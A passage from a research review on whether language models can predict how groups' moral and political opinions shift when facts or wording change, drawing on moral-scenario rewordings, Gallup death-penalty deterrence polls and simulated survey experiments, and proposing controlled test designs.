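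Two other results do separate these models from people. The models' agreement with people fell from .99 to just over .60, a drop that was significant even after correction. Schröder and colleagues also fitted lines predicting the ratings after rewording from the original ratings, and separate lines for people and for each model fitted significantly better than a shared line. This second result shows only that the patterns differ, because a model that responded to every edit could still produce it by giving more extreme ratings than people.

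Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalize by textual similarity rather than meaning. That describes GPT-4o-mini well, but it is too strong for Llama and Centaur, whose ratings moved a little over half as far as people's. Some of that movement may be a response to the new wording, since rewordings that keep the meaning can also change models' answers. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), the most common answer stayed the same across three such wordings in only 50 to 75% of dilemmas. Without also testing rewordings that keep the meaning, we can't tell how much of a shift comes from the changed fact.

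### Newer models and the debate about Centaur

All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 30 pairs on current ones. The closest newer evidence is in Wu and Shi's *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026). They gave Google's Gemma 4 a scenario about an employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers, and had it complete a sentence about why he acted as he did. It named a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in at most 1% of completions. When they added a sentence that gave him a grudge, the figure rose to between 55% and 93%, depending on what he did about the problem. When they instead added a sentence about moving an armchair, it was 0 to 7%.

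Gemma 4 therefore responded to the content of the addition, and the armchair sentence is a good control for the effect of adding text. But a grudge nearly states the motive, so this is an easier test than changing "wrongfully" to "rightfully". Wu and Shi also had no human answers to the version with the grudge, so they couldn't check whether the model's answers shifted by the right amount.

A model can match a change in people's verdicts without matching their reasons for it. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared how people and five models judged a physician who either kept quiet about a colleague's fraudulent billing or reported it. Both people and models thought better of his character when he reported it. People's ratings of how much he wanted to help others hardly changed (−0.01 on a six-point scale),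 but every model's rose, by 0.65 to 3.52 points.

A newer model might also pass only because it had seen the test. Schröder and colleagues published all 30 pairs, with people's average ratings, in August 2025. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* raises a similar problem with a published scenario about insider trading. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never broke the rules in 27,000 altered versions of it. They may consistently object to insider trading, or they may have learned to recognize this scenario. A fair test of current models would need new edits.

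Centaur's makers have not directly answered the criticism about rewordings. But Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* that Centaur predicted people's choices better than its base model on tasks outside its training set. The average improvement was 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This is evidence that training on human choices carries over to some new experiments, but the paper doesn't test small changes of meaning in moral scenarios.

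Researchers also dispute whether Centaur uses the content of a task at all. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order always to answer "J". Centaur should then have stopped predicting human choices, but it still predicted them better than specialized psychological models did. It did best with the original instructions, so they had some effect. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Centaur's developers had not responded to questions about a later critique when the article was published.

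Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, found evidence to the contrary. They trained 14 smaller models on Centaur's data, then hid the content of the stimuli and feedback but left each participant's earlier choices visible. This removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and pushed their predictions below chance, so earlier choices alone can't explain the models' accuracy. But the finding does little to answer Schröder and colleagues' criticism of Centaur, because participants in most of these experiments make many choices in a row, while a moral rating depends on a single sentence that a model can use without capturing what has changed.

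### Edits that should move one group and leave another still

Schröder and colleagues compared the models with Americans in general, so their experiment can't show whether a model represents a particular group's reasons. Dillion and colleagues found correlations above .93 across genders and age groups, but if men and women rate the scenarios almost alike, a single set of ratings will fit both.

The prisoners scenario suggests how this test could be applied to groups. People disagreed more about the campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners than about any other item, with a standard deviation of 2.93 points. Some may have condemned it because the prisoners were guilty. Others may oppose prison itself and approve whether the prisoners are guilty or innocent, so an unchanged rating would be correct for them.

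Researchers could therefore choose edits according to which objection each one removes. In Alder, most opponents of paying kidney donors worry about exploitation, while in Birch most object to any sale of organs. Suppose people object in the same numbers, and on the same grounds, when a clinic pays a poor man a small sum for his kidney. If people who worry about exploitation would object just as much to underpaying him for a bicycle, reasons predict these results:

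| Scenario | Think it wrong in Alder | Think it wrong in Birch | Change in Alder minus change in Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic pays a poor man a small sum for his kidney | 60% | 60% | |
| *Poor* becomes *rich* | 10% | 50% | −40 points |
| *Kidney* becomes *bicycle* | 50% | 10% | +40 points |
| The clinic pays him *on a Tuesday* | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The last column would be all zeros for a model that copied its answers from the original wording or followed a learned script. Using edits in both directions also helps expose a model that relies on demographic averages, because a model that always predicts more opposition in Birch would be wrong about the bicycle.

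A model could still pass by learning only which words matter in each town. Wording the same change in several ways would help, for example by replacing "poor" with a description of the man's debts. Researchers should also find out each group's reasons from its members beforehand, and drop edits that people in a pilot study mistake for typing errors.

Such a test needs many more people than Schröder and colleagues had. With 300 respondents per town for each version, the 40-point difference would have a margin of error of about 10 points. Their sample included 80 Black participants, or about 40 per version. A change in this group's rating of one scenario would therefore have a margin of error of roughly 0.9 points on the nine-point scale, and comparing that change with another group's would add more error.

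Current persona prompts may also be too weak for the task. In Wu and Dreher's study, a difference of 15.7 years in the persona's age changed the models' ratings by at most 0.22 points. The human data didn't include individual ages, so the size of the real age effect is unknown. Binz and colleagues found that adding details such as age, nationality and education to their prompts barely improved predictions of individual people's responses, even in experiments where age is known to matter. Prompts could still help with group averages, which that analysis didn't measure.

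*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) used the language of the prompt, instead of a persona, to stand for a community. It gave models 15 scenarios that should divide communities with different institutions and nine controls that should not, each in nine languages. The models' moral ratings varied across languages no more on the 15 scenarios than on the controls. We would expect this result from models that don't represent the communities' reasons, though the language of a prompt may also be too weak a hint about whose opinion to predict.

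## Asking what a group would think if a fact were different: deterrence and the death penalty

Schröder and colleagues changed the facts of their scenarios without saying so. A pollster can also ask openly what people would think if a fact were different. In a test based on such a question, called a premise change, the researcher alters a fact that bears on a moral issue, and the opinion model predicts how far the group's answers will shift.

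The death penalty suits this kind of test because one of the main arguments for it is the factual claim that it deters murder, which many supporters believe. The polling firm Gallup has asked Americans about the penalty since 1936, and in some years it also asked what they would think if that claim were false.

### How much support depended on deterrence

In June 1991, 76% of Americans told Gallup that they favored the death penalty for murder. Gallup then asked these supporters to suppose that new evidence showed that the penalty "does not act as a deterrent to murder". Radelet and Akers (1996) report in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* that support fell to 52% of all respondents. This 24-point drop means that about a third of the support depended on deterrence, at least by people's own account.

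The figures for 1986 are less certain. Radelet and Akers report that support fell from 70% to 51%, but *How and Why Public Opinion on the Death Penalty Changed*, on the history website Bunk, gives a fall from 71% to 55%. The Bunk article, which summarizes an analysis by Hans Zeisel and Alec Gallup, also reports that support fell to 52% when the alternative was life without parole. The two results may be swapped in the article, because Gallup's own tables show that 55% preferred the death penalty to life imprisonment in January 1986. The deterrence figure was therefore probably 51% or 52%. On Radelet and Akers' numbers, 19 of the 70 points, or 27% of support, depended on deterrence.

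These polls had no control question. In 1991, Gallup asked only supporters the follow-up question, so any change of mind could only lower support. If one supporter in ten would have switched after any challenging follow-up, that alone would explain almost 8 points of the 24-point drop.

Another result from 1991 makes this worry more serious. Radelet and Akers report that support fell to 53% when life without parole was available as an alternative, almost the same fall for a quite different reason. Both changes may have moved the same weakly committed supporters. But the fall isn't always the same size. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *PUBLIC OPINION*, a 2003 Harris poll found that 69% supported the death penalty, but only 37% would if they believed that many innocent people were convicted of murder.

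### Stated reasons and operative reasons

We can call a reason operative if a person's view would change without it. The reasons people state may not be the operative ones.

Ellsworth and Ross (1983), in *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, surveyed 500 residents of northern California, of whom 58.8% favored the death penalty, 30.8% opposed it and the rest were undecided. People tended to endorse every reason on their own side. For example, Radelet and Akers report that 82% of supporters but only 3.1% of opponents agreed that capital punishment was needed to show criminals "that we really mean business". Yet respondents indicated that their attitude would not change if their beliefs about deterrence were wrong. Ellsworth and Ross concluded that the attitude did not come from a set of reasoned beliefs and might be an emotional expression of a person's ideological self-image.

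Radelet and Akers conclude nearly the opposite from the Gallup polls, that deterrence is one of the most important foundations of support. The evidence conflicts less than the conclusions, because about two-thirds of the death penalty supporters Gallup polled in 1991 kept their view, as Ellsworth and Ross describe, while a large minority did not.

An open question about reasons gives different results again. *American Public Opinion on the Death Penalty* (Gross, 1998) reports that only 13% of supporters in the 1991 poll named deterrence. Half said "a life for a life", and 19% wanted to stop murderers from killing again.

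Suppose a model had used people's beliefs or stated reasons to predict Gallup's results.

| Poll | Who gives up their support, according to the model | Predicted fall | Observed fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Every supporter who believes that the penalty deters murder | about 55 points | 19 points |
| 1991 | Every supporter who names deterrence as a reason | about 10 points | 24 points |

The 55 points are an estimate. Gallup found in January 1986 that 61% of Americans believed the death penalty deterred murder. Bunk reports that 20% of those who did not favor the penalty also believed this, or about 6% of the population. Subtracting them from the 61% leaves 55% who both favored the penalty and believed it deterred murder.

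A model that relies on everything people endorse can therefore predict far too large a shift. In 1986, its error would have been 36 points, compared with 19 for a model that predicted no change. A model that relies only on the first reason people mention can predict too small a shift, as the 1991 figures show.

The excessive prediction for 1986 doesn't prove that people's reasons were rationalizations. Someone who thinks that the death penalty deters murder and that murderers deserve to die has two sufficient reasons to support it, and would still support it after losing one. A survey could distinguish rationalization from having several sufficient reasons by removing several factual reasons at once. For example, it could ask people to suppose that the penalty does not deter murder, that it saves no money and that murderers would otherwise never leave prison. However, people could accept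 all of these suppositions and still believe that murderers deserve to die, because that belief doesn't depend on such facts.

### Stipulated facts, real evidence and existing beliefs

Gallup's follow-up question uses a **stipulated fact**. Gallup asks respondents to assume a claim is true and say what they would then think. This isolates a single fact, but people have to predict their own reactions, and some may not really accept the claim.

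Mentioning an argument is a weaker intervention than asking people to suppose a fact is different. Gross describes a 1994 poll that randomly included or left out each of two arguments, that justice requires "an eye for an eye" and that the penalty discriminates against minorities and poor people. Support was between 78% and 82% in all four versions. Gross compares supporting the death penalty to being a Republican or a Red Sox fan. If he is right, predicting no change will often be correct, and test designers have to find the facts that do change people's views.

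Researchers can instead show people real evidence, or invented evidence presented as real. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty descriptions of two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deterred murder and one finding that it did not. Participants considered the study that agreed with them more convincing. After reading both, supporters said they had become more in favor of the death penalty, and opponents said they had become more opposed.

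A model that used Gallup's follow-up to predict the result of this experiment would fail, because it would predict that doubts about deterrence weaken support. Gallup's respondents had to take the fact as given, while the students could reject the evidence for it and had also read a study on the other side. The students also estimated how much their own views had changed. When Miller and colleagues (1993) compared attitudes measured before and after a similar exercise, they did not find the same polarization. The experiment is better evidence that people judge evidence by their existing views than that mixed evidence moves their views further apart.

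One-sided evidence can lower support for the death penalty. Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in *Furman v. Georgia* (1972) that Americans who were fully informed about the death penalty would reject it, unless they supported it as retribution. Sarat and Vidmar (1976) tested this claim, known as the Marshall hypothesis, by giving residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, essays about the penalty. Support fell among people who read about whether it is useful, including the research on deterrence, but those who strongly endorsed retribution changed their views less.

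The effect may not last. Bohm and colleagues followed students who took a college course on the death penalty. Support was lower at the end of the course, but two to three years later it had returned most of the way to its starting level. A model could therefore correctly predict the students' views at the end of the course and be wrong about their views later. The course also covered much more than deterrence, so the study doesn't show which facts changed students' minds.

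The third design compares people who already have different factual beliefs. *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (Oliphant and Cerda, 2026) reports a survey of 3,554 adults, of whom 66% favored the penalty and 39% believed that it deterred serious crime. Pew Research Center's *Supporters of the death penalty think it is morally justified* reports that 50% of supporters and 17% of opponents held this belief. Given the same figures for each party, we can calculate support among believers and nonbelievers in that party.

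| | Favor the penalty | Favor it, among those who believe it deters | Favor it, among those who do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 66% | about 86% | about 55% |
| Republicans and leaners | 84% | about 91% | about 77% |
| Democrats and leaners | 51% | about 77% | about 43% |

If everyone stopped believing in deterrence, and former believers then had the same opinions as current nonbelievers, support for the death penalty would fall 11 points, from 66% to about 55%. That is less than half the 24-point fall in the 1991 poll, though the polls are 35 years apart and used different methods.

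The comparison can't show whether people favor the penalty because they think it deters crime or, as Ellsworth and Ross would expect, believe it deters crime because they favor it. Party may also influence both views. Groups that are more likely to believe in deterrence aren't always more likely to favor the penalty. Adults under 30 are more likely than older groups to believe in deterrence (46%, compared with 37%) but less likely to favor the penalty (59%, compared with 66% to 70%).

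Changes over time have the same weakness. Between 1985 and 2011, belief in deterrence fell from 62% to 32% in Gallup's polls, while support for the death penalty fell only from 72% to 61%. Many other things changed in those years, so we can't infer from the smaller fall in support how many people's views depended on deterrence.

### A premise-change test for opinion models

An opinion model has to predict the design that the survey uses. Since a stipulated fact isolates the premise best, a test could randomly give each respondent one of three versions of the death penalty question:

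- the ordinary question;
- the question after "Suppose new evidence proved that the death penalty does not lower the murder rate";
- the question after an irrelevant premise of similar length, such as "Suppose new evidence proved that most murder trials begin in the morning".

Everyone should answer, including opponents, so that opinion can move in either direction. Before the survey, the researchers register the model's prediction for each group and each version. The shift in group *g* is then

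Δ*g* = support given no deterrence − support given the irrelevant premise

Subtracting the control removes the effect that any "suppose" sentence has. If people hardly respond to the time of the trials but the model predicts a 10-point fall, the model is responding to the form of the question. If it also predicts a 10-point fall for deterrence, its Δ is zero and it gets no credit.

The test should score the error in each Δ and, separately, the error in the difference between groups. The average alone is a poor guide because a model may have learned from the 1991 result, which has been in print for decades, that about a third of support disappears. The following table uses the 2026 party figures to show the predictions of some simple rules, none of which represents why a particular person supports the penalty.

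| Rule | Fall among Republicans (points) | Fall among Democrats (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the new fact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the 24-point fall of 1991 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Remove the same share of support as in 1991 | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| Remove every supporter who believes in deterrence | 50 | 19 | 31 |
| Give everyone the opinions of nonbelievers in their party | 7 | 8 | −1 |

These rules are null baselines. If support fell by 30 points among Republicans and 6 among Democrats, a model that predicted both falls would beat every rule in the table, and its success would be much harder to attribute to the 1991 poll.

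Measuring the difference with a margin of error of about 5 points takes up to 1,500 people per party for each of the two versions being compared, or about 6,000 in all. The ordinary question requires an additional group, which can be smaller if it is only used to check whether the irrelevant premise affects answers.

All versions should also use the same survey method. In October 2026, Gallup found that 49% of Americans favored the death penalty, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Entries tagged with “Gallup”*. Pew's mostly online survey had found 66% three months earlier. Oliphant and Cerda report that Pew's telephone surveys in 2019 and 2020 found support 9 to 13 points lower than its online surveys did at about the same time. Comparing versions within a single survey removes much of this difference.

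A model that has only learned that weakening an argument lowers support could still predict the right direction, and perhaps even a larger fall among people who believe the argument. It would help to also ask the reverse question, in which new evidence proves that the death penalty does lower the murder rate. Such a model might predict a rise in support about as large as the earlier fall. The real rise might be smaller, because only 7% of opponents in 1991 named the lack of deterrence as a reason, while 41% said that it was wrong to take a life. But stated reasons are an uncertain guide, as supporters' answers showed, so the survey would have to measure the actual rise.

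A premise about wrongful convictions would test a different reason. Republicans are also more likely than Democrats to believe that there are adequate safeguards against executing an innocent person (38% versus 14%). A model that predicted the same pattern of shifts for both premises would probably be wrong about at least one.

When a model fails, the researchers should check whether it can correctly estimate what the groups believe. They can ask it what share of each party thinks the death penalty deters crime and compare its answers with Pew's 55% and 25%. If the answers are wrong, they can add the correct figures to the prompt and rerun the test. If the model then succeeds, it failed the first time because it lacked the correct figures. If it still fails, it may be wrong about how much the belief matters to each group.

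A correct prediction for each party would be good evidence that a model represents how much that party's support depends on deterrence. It wouldn't show that the model represents the reasons for the remaining support, which could include retribution and party loyalty, because the test doesn't change them.

No published study appears to have run this test on language models and compared the shifts they predict for each group with human answers. In the closest work, models predict the results of randomized experiments in which people read a message, which is more like showing people evidence than asking them to suppose a fact is true.

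## Predicting how people respond to new information in experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then ask everyone the same question. The difference between the groups' average answers is the treatment effect. To predict it, an opinion model has to estimate how the texts change people's answers, which answer frequencies alone don't reveal. The strongest evidence for opinion models comes from predictions of this kind.

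In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts.

### How to simulate an experiment

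GPT-4 received the profile of a fictional participant, the text from one condition of the experiment and the survey question. According to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article in a German newspaper, the profile gave age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook. The researchers simulated a representative sample in each condition and subtracted one average from another:

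predicted effect = average simulated answer with the text − average simulated answer without it

Subtracting the control group's result from the treated group's cancels many of a simulation's errors. Suppose a text raises real support for a policy from 55% to 58%, while simulated support rises from 70% to 76%. The simulation is 15 points too high without the text and 18 points too high with it, but its predicted effect is only 3 points too high.

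An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covered 476 effects and 105,165 participants. The correlation between predicted and real effects was .85 overall and .90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data. The second figure is strong evidence that GPT-4 was not just recalling results. This check is harder to repeat on current models because, as Hewitt points out in *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025), they have more of the studies in their training data and can search the web.

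### Good rankings, inflated effects

GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the study. The correlation does not reflect this error, as was also true of the moral ratings. If three texts have real effects of 2, 4 and 6 points and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is 1, but the average error is 4 points, the same as for a program that predicts no effect for any text. Halving the predictions would remove the error, but researchers would need results from similar human experiments to know to do this.

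Human forecasters also overestimate effects, as taz notes. They and GPT-4 may both tend to expect a treatment to work. But this tendency can't explain the correlation, because a program that predicted the same effect for every text wouldn't rank the texts at all.

A more detailed script could do better. GPT-4 may have learned that correcting a factual mistake strongly affects answers about that fact, while a moral appeal hardly affects support for a policy. Learning which kinds of experiment have large effects might be enough to produce a high correlation across 70 experiments on different subjects, even if the model had learned nothing about what a particular audience cares about.

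Megastudies remove some of these easy differences because they test many interventions against the same outcome. On 606 effects from 15 megastudies, Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Some of the decline may instead come from the field experiments among these studies, which measure what people do outside a survey.

Matching pooled forecasts is still hard, because pooling cancels many individual errors. Bickley also reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts gave more accurate results than either alone, so the model and the forecasters must make partly different mistakes.

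### Accuracy within groups and differences between them

Bickley reports that GPT-4 performed broadly well across demographic groups and was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. This doesn't mean that it could predict how the groups' responses differ. In the following invented example, a model makes the same predictions for both parties.

| | Effect on Democrats | Effect on Republicans | Difference | Predicted for both |
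|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Text B | 6 | 5 | +1 | 5.5 |
| Text C | 10 | 11 | −1 | 10.5 |

The model's predictions correlate at .99 with the real effects in each party, although it predicts the same effects for Democrats and Republicans. If the two parties have different reasons for their views, the evidence will be in the difference between their real effects, which the model always predicts to be zero.

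GPT-4 did much worse at predicting differences in how strongly a text affects, for example, men and women. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that in the working-paper version, GPT-4's predictions had low correlations with these demographic interaction effects. Cui and colleagues found a similar gap when they replicated psychology experiments. *The AI interviewer* reports that GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 experiments but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another.

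Sampling error in the human data partly explains the low correlations. The experiments in the archive averaged about 1,700 participants. With two conditions and a yes-or-no question, the margin of error for the overall effect is about 5 points. For the difference between the effects on two equally large subgroups, it doubles to nearly 10 points. Most real differences are probably smaller than that, so even a perfect model's predictions would correlate poorly with the measured differences. Neither the low correlations nor the high average correlation therefore shows whether GPT-4 represents groups' reasons.

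### Simulating 391 people one by one

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared each person with their simulated counterpart. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. On each topic, participants rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale, read three comments from a Reddit debate forum, and rated their agreement again. They also ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

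Each simulated counterpart read the same comments. Its prompt contained the participant's starting opinion, familiarity with the topic, demographic traits and personality scores.

| Model | Average final opinion, people minus model | Average error per person |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.02 | 0.64 |
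| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |

Only Llama showed a significant bias in one direction after correction for the number of tests. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest bias but the second-largest error per person, because its predictions were too high for some people and too low for others. When Pohl and colleagues looked at each topic and set of comments separately, they also found differences that had canceled out in the total.

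Low bias is easy to achieve here because the overall distribution of opinions changed little after people read the comments. A program that repeated each person's starting opinion would also show little bias, and its error per person would be the average size of people's changes in opinion. A model has to have a lower error than that before we can say it predicted anyone's change of mind.

The models also changed their opinions more often than people did, but in smaller steps. Many people kept exactly the same opinion, and those who changed often moved a long way. Most of the models gave too few extreme answers.

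The simulations failed when the models had to guess people's starting opinions from the rest of their profiles. The guesses did not match the human distribution, and the final opinions were significantly biased for all six models. But this test scored the final opinion rather than the change. A model that guessed a person's starting opinion one step too high and then predicted the change perfectly would still end one step too high. The failure shows that a profile isn't enough to recover someone's opinion, but it is weaker evidence about whether the models can predict the effect of an argument.

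Pohl and colleagues found that removing demographic and personality traits from the prompts of three models made no consistent difference. These traits had little relation to how people's opinions changed, so even a perfect model could have made little use of them.

### Which comments convinced people

The rankings of the comments give more direct evidence about reasons, because a model that knows why a person changed their mind should know which argument did it. Pohl and colleagues measured agreement between each person and the matching simulation with Kendall's rank correlation:

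τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) / all pairs

Three comments form three pairs. The six models' averages ranged from −0.04 to 0.02, so a model and a person put about half the pairs in the same order, as they would by chance.

This result should be compared with how closely the average human ranking agrees with any one person's. Even that agreement might be weak, because people disagreed widely about which comments were convincing. The models tended to favor the same comments whichever person they were simulating, so they did not reproduce the variety in what convinces people, though the profiles may have contained too little information to do so. Pohl and colleagues also leave open whether the comments a model ranks highly change its simulated opinion more.

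Besides the comments, the wording of the rated statement affected some models' predictions. Half the participants had rated a statement in favor of each idea, and half had rated its negation. When Gemini simulated people who saw the statement in favor of a basic income, their support for the idea fell by 0.54 points on average, compared with 0.05 for those who saw the opposite statement. Real participants' support fell by similar amounts, 0.43 and 0.36.

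### Arguments that people have a motive to reject

In motivated reasoning, people process information in a way that favors a conclusion they already prefer, such as their party's position, so a convincing argument may fail to persuade them. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political experiments on ten language models. The original experiments had 8,558 human participants in total.

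In one of these experiments, people read about a 2007 energy law. Telling some of them that they would later have to justify their party affiliation made them more likely to take their party's side. In another, people read arguments about oil drilling or the DREAM Act, an immigration bill, and followed their party when the text described the parties as polarized.

For these two experiments, Pate and colleagues sorted each change relative to the control group into three categories: a significant increase, a significant decrease or no significant change. On the energy law, seven models chose the right category in 36% to 71% of comparisons. On drilling and the DREAM Act, four models did so in 17% to 54%. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, and always naming the most common category could be right more often. No model was reliably good. For example, GPT-4o mini's results correlated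 with the human ones at .53 on the energy law but at −.26 in the other experiment.

These numbers are weaker evidence against opinion models than they seem. In the main runs, Pate and colleagues gave the models no persona, and therefore no party affiliation. Where the original results were split by party, they compared the models with Democrats, reasoning that language models tend to lean left. A model whose own answers don't shift with a party's endorsement may still predict that a Republican's would. The researchers did add demographic traits for some models in an experiment on fracking and nanotechnology, and found no reason to change their conclusion.

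The three categories also depend on sample size. Some conditions had only 44 simulated answers, and a model would get no credit for predicting a change in the right direction if the change wasn't significant. The researchers also had to exclude several models that declined to answer too often, including Claude 4.5 Haiku in all four experiments.

### Information that people may already have

People can also have good reason to ignore information, such as already knowing it. *LLM Survey Framework* (Wu, Xi and Xie, 2025) tested whether GPT-4.1 reproduces a finding by Weber and colleagues, who surveyed American households in ten waves between 2018 and 2023. They found that telling people about inflation changed their expectations a great deal when inflation was low, but much less when it was high and people were presumably already paying attention to it.

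For each wave, Wu and colleagues put the same 200 personas in a control group and in groups that learned the latest inflation rate, the target of the US central bank or the bank's forecast. Their measure of influence compares how closely people's final forecasts follow their earlier ones:

influence = (slope with information − slope without it) / slope without it

Suppose that in the control group, people who started with a forecast 1 point higher also ended 0.8 points higher. If the gap was only 0.4 points among people who received the information, the influence is −0.5, so the information halved the weight they gave their earlier forecast. A value of −1 would mean they ignored their earlier forecast entirely.

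This influence faded as inflation rose in both the simulation and the real surveys. A script in which information always moves people by the same amount would not produce that pattern. The match in individual survey waves is much less certain.

| Information | Waves | Correlation between simulated and human influence | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest inflation rate | 10 | .62 | −.02 to .90 |
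| Central bank's target | 7 | .71 | −.09 to .95 |
| Central bank's forecast | 6 | −.24 | −.88 to .71 |
| All three | 23 | .31 | −.12 to .64 |

The intervals, calculated from the number of waves, all include zero. Wu and colleagues attribute the weak agreement to noise in the human surveys. That explanation is plausible but hard to confirm with so few waves.

Contamination is also a concern because GPT-4.1's training data run to June 2024, after the last human survey. The prompt told the model to ignore later events, and when the researchers asked about events such as the September 11 attacks, the personas almost always denied knowing about them beforehand. But as in Doudkin's study, information can still affect a model's answers when the model denies having it. Here, that information would include later inflation and how households reacted to it.

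### Why the results can all be right

The four studies scored different things.

| Study | Unit | Starting point | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashokkumar and colleagues | Average effect of a text | Simulated control group | Correlation with real effects |
| Pohl and colleagues | One person's final opinion | The person's real opinion, or a guess | Bias and error per person |
| Pate and colleagues | Average change in a condition | Simulated control group | Direction, or no significant change |
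| Wu and colleagues | Influence of a fact in one survey wave | Simulated person's own forecast | Correlation with human surveys |

A model can predict the average response to new information exactly and still predict individual responses poorly. For example, 10 people out of 100 might move two steps toward agreement after reading a text while the rest stay where they are, and a model might predict that 20 of the others move one step each. Both averages rise by 0.2 steps, so the predicted treatment effect is exactly right. But the model's average error per person is 0.4 steps, twice that of a program that predicts no change for anyone. The models in the UK study showed the same pattern, moving more often than people but by less.

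Errors about individuals matter less when the question is about a group's reasons, as long as the model accurately estimates how common each reason is in the group. It doesn't need to identify which residents of Alder worry about exploitation.

Another part of the disagreement comes from how studies handle error in the simulated starting opinion. Subtracting a simulated control group cancels much of that error. Pohl and colleagues instead scored final opinions, which still contain the error unless the researchers supply the real starting opinion.

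### Realistic answers and accurate effects

In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) scored the same simulated answers both ways. They used an experiment that tested 11 messages about climate change on 59,508 people in 62 countries, and simulated each participant with three small models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku.

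The models' predictions of each person's answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, close to the 23 to 24 points for two regressions trained on human answers. But their predictions of treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with a little over 4 for the regressions. The models predicted effects only slightly better in countries where they predicted answers better (a correlation of .10).

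Researchers often try to improve a simulation by showing the model how similar people answered. In Li and Ji's test, this made the answers more accurate for all three models but made the predicted effects of new information worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Another prompt focused on reasons, telling the model to work from a person's values to their beliefs and sense of obligation, and from there to an answer. It improved the predicted effects in eight of the nine combinations but didn't consistently make the answers more accurate. Even with that prompt, the error was still more than 5 points.

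Li and Ji also edited three of the messages to see whether the predictions followed the argument. They paraphrased each message, removed its persuasive content or reversed it. Reversing the message about scientific consensus lowered GPT-4o-mini's predicted effect on belief in climate change by 4.5 points and on support for climate policy by 3.7 points. A model following a script in which every message works equally well would not have lowered its predictions. The milder edits sometimes lowered the predictions by similar amounts, but predicted attitudes generally moved with the direction of the argument.

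Predictions of what people would do showed no such pattern. For the consensus message, the predicted effect on environmentally friendly action rose by 3.5 points when the persuasive content was removed and fell by 1.3 when the message was reversed. GPT-4o-mini seems to have predicted action largely from belief. The two correlated at .11 among people, but at .39 in its ordinary simulations and .75 with the prompt about values and obligations. *HouseholdBench* (2026), which tests predictions of household finances, makes a related criticism of earlier work on economic policy, which checked models only against what people said they would do, not against what households did after real events.

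The participants in the climate experiment read only the original messages. Nobody knows how far their beliefs would have shifted after reading the reversed ones, so the 4.5-point fall may be too large or too small. Giving the reversed messages to people would settle this. If the study included enough respondents from two groups that doubt climate policy for different reasons, it would also show whether a model can predict which group's beliefs each argument would shift.

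## Wording and framing effects known from human surveys

Li and Ji had no human answers for their edits, but pollsters have them for edits that change a question's wording and leave its facts the same. Some of these edits change people's answers by 40 or 50 percentage points, and others have no effect. An opinion model should reproduce both results.

### A test with two sides

To measure a wording effect, pollsters randomly give each respondent one of two versions of a question:

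*W* = share giving an answer under wording B − share giving the same answer under wording A

Two wordings are neutral paraphrases if *W* is close to zero in people, and the change of wording is loaded if *W* is clearly above or below zero. A researcher can test an opinion model on both kinds of pair and compare its *W* with the human *W*.

| | Neutral paraphrases don't change the model's answers | Neutral paraphrases change them |
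|---|---|---|
| Loaded wordings change the model's answers | Same pattern as people | Sensitive to any change of form |
| Loaded wordings don't change them | Insensitive to wording | Opposite of people |

Either half of the test is easy to pass alone. A program that gives the same answer to every question has perfect paraphrase consistency, meaning its answers don't change when only the wording does. A program whose answers change after any edit will respond to every loaded wording. If a model's answers stay the same after neutral rewording and change after loaded wording, as people's do, they must also change in the right direction and by about the right amount. The neutral half also supplies the control that Schröder and colleagues' edits to the moral facts lacked.

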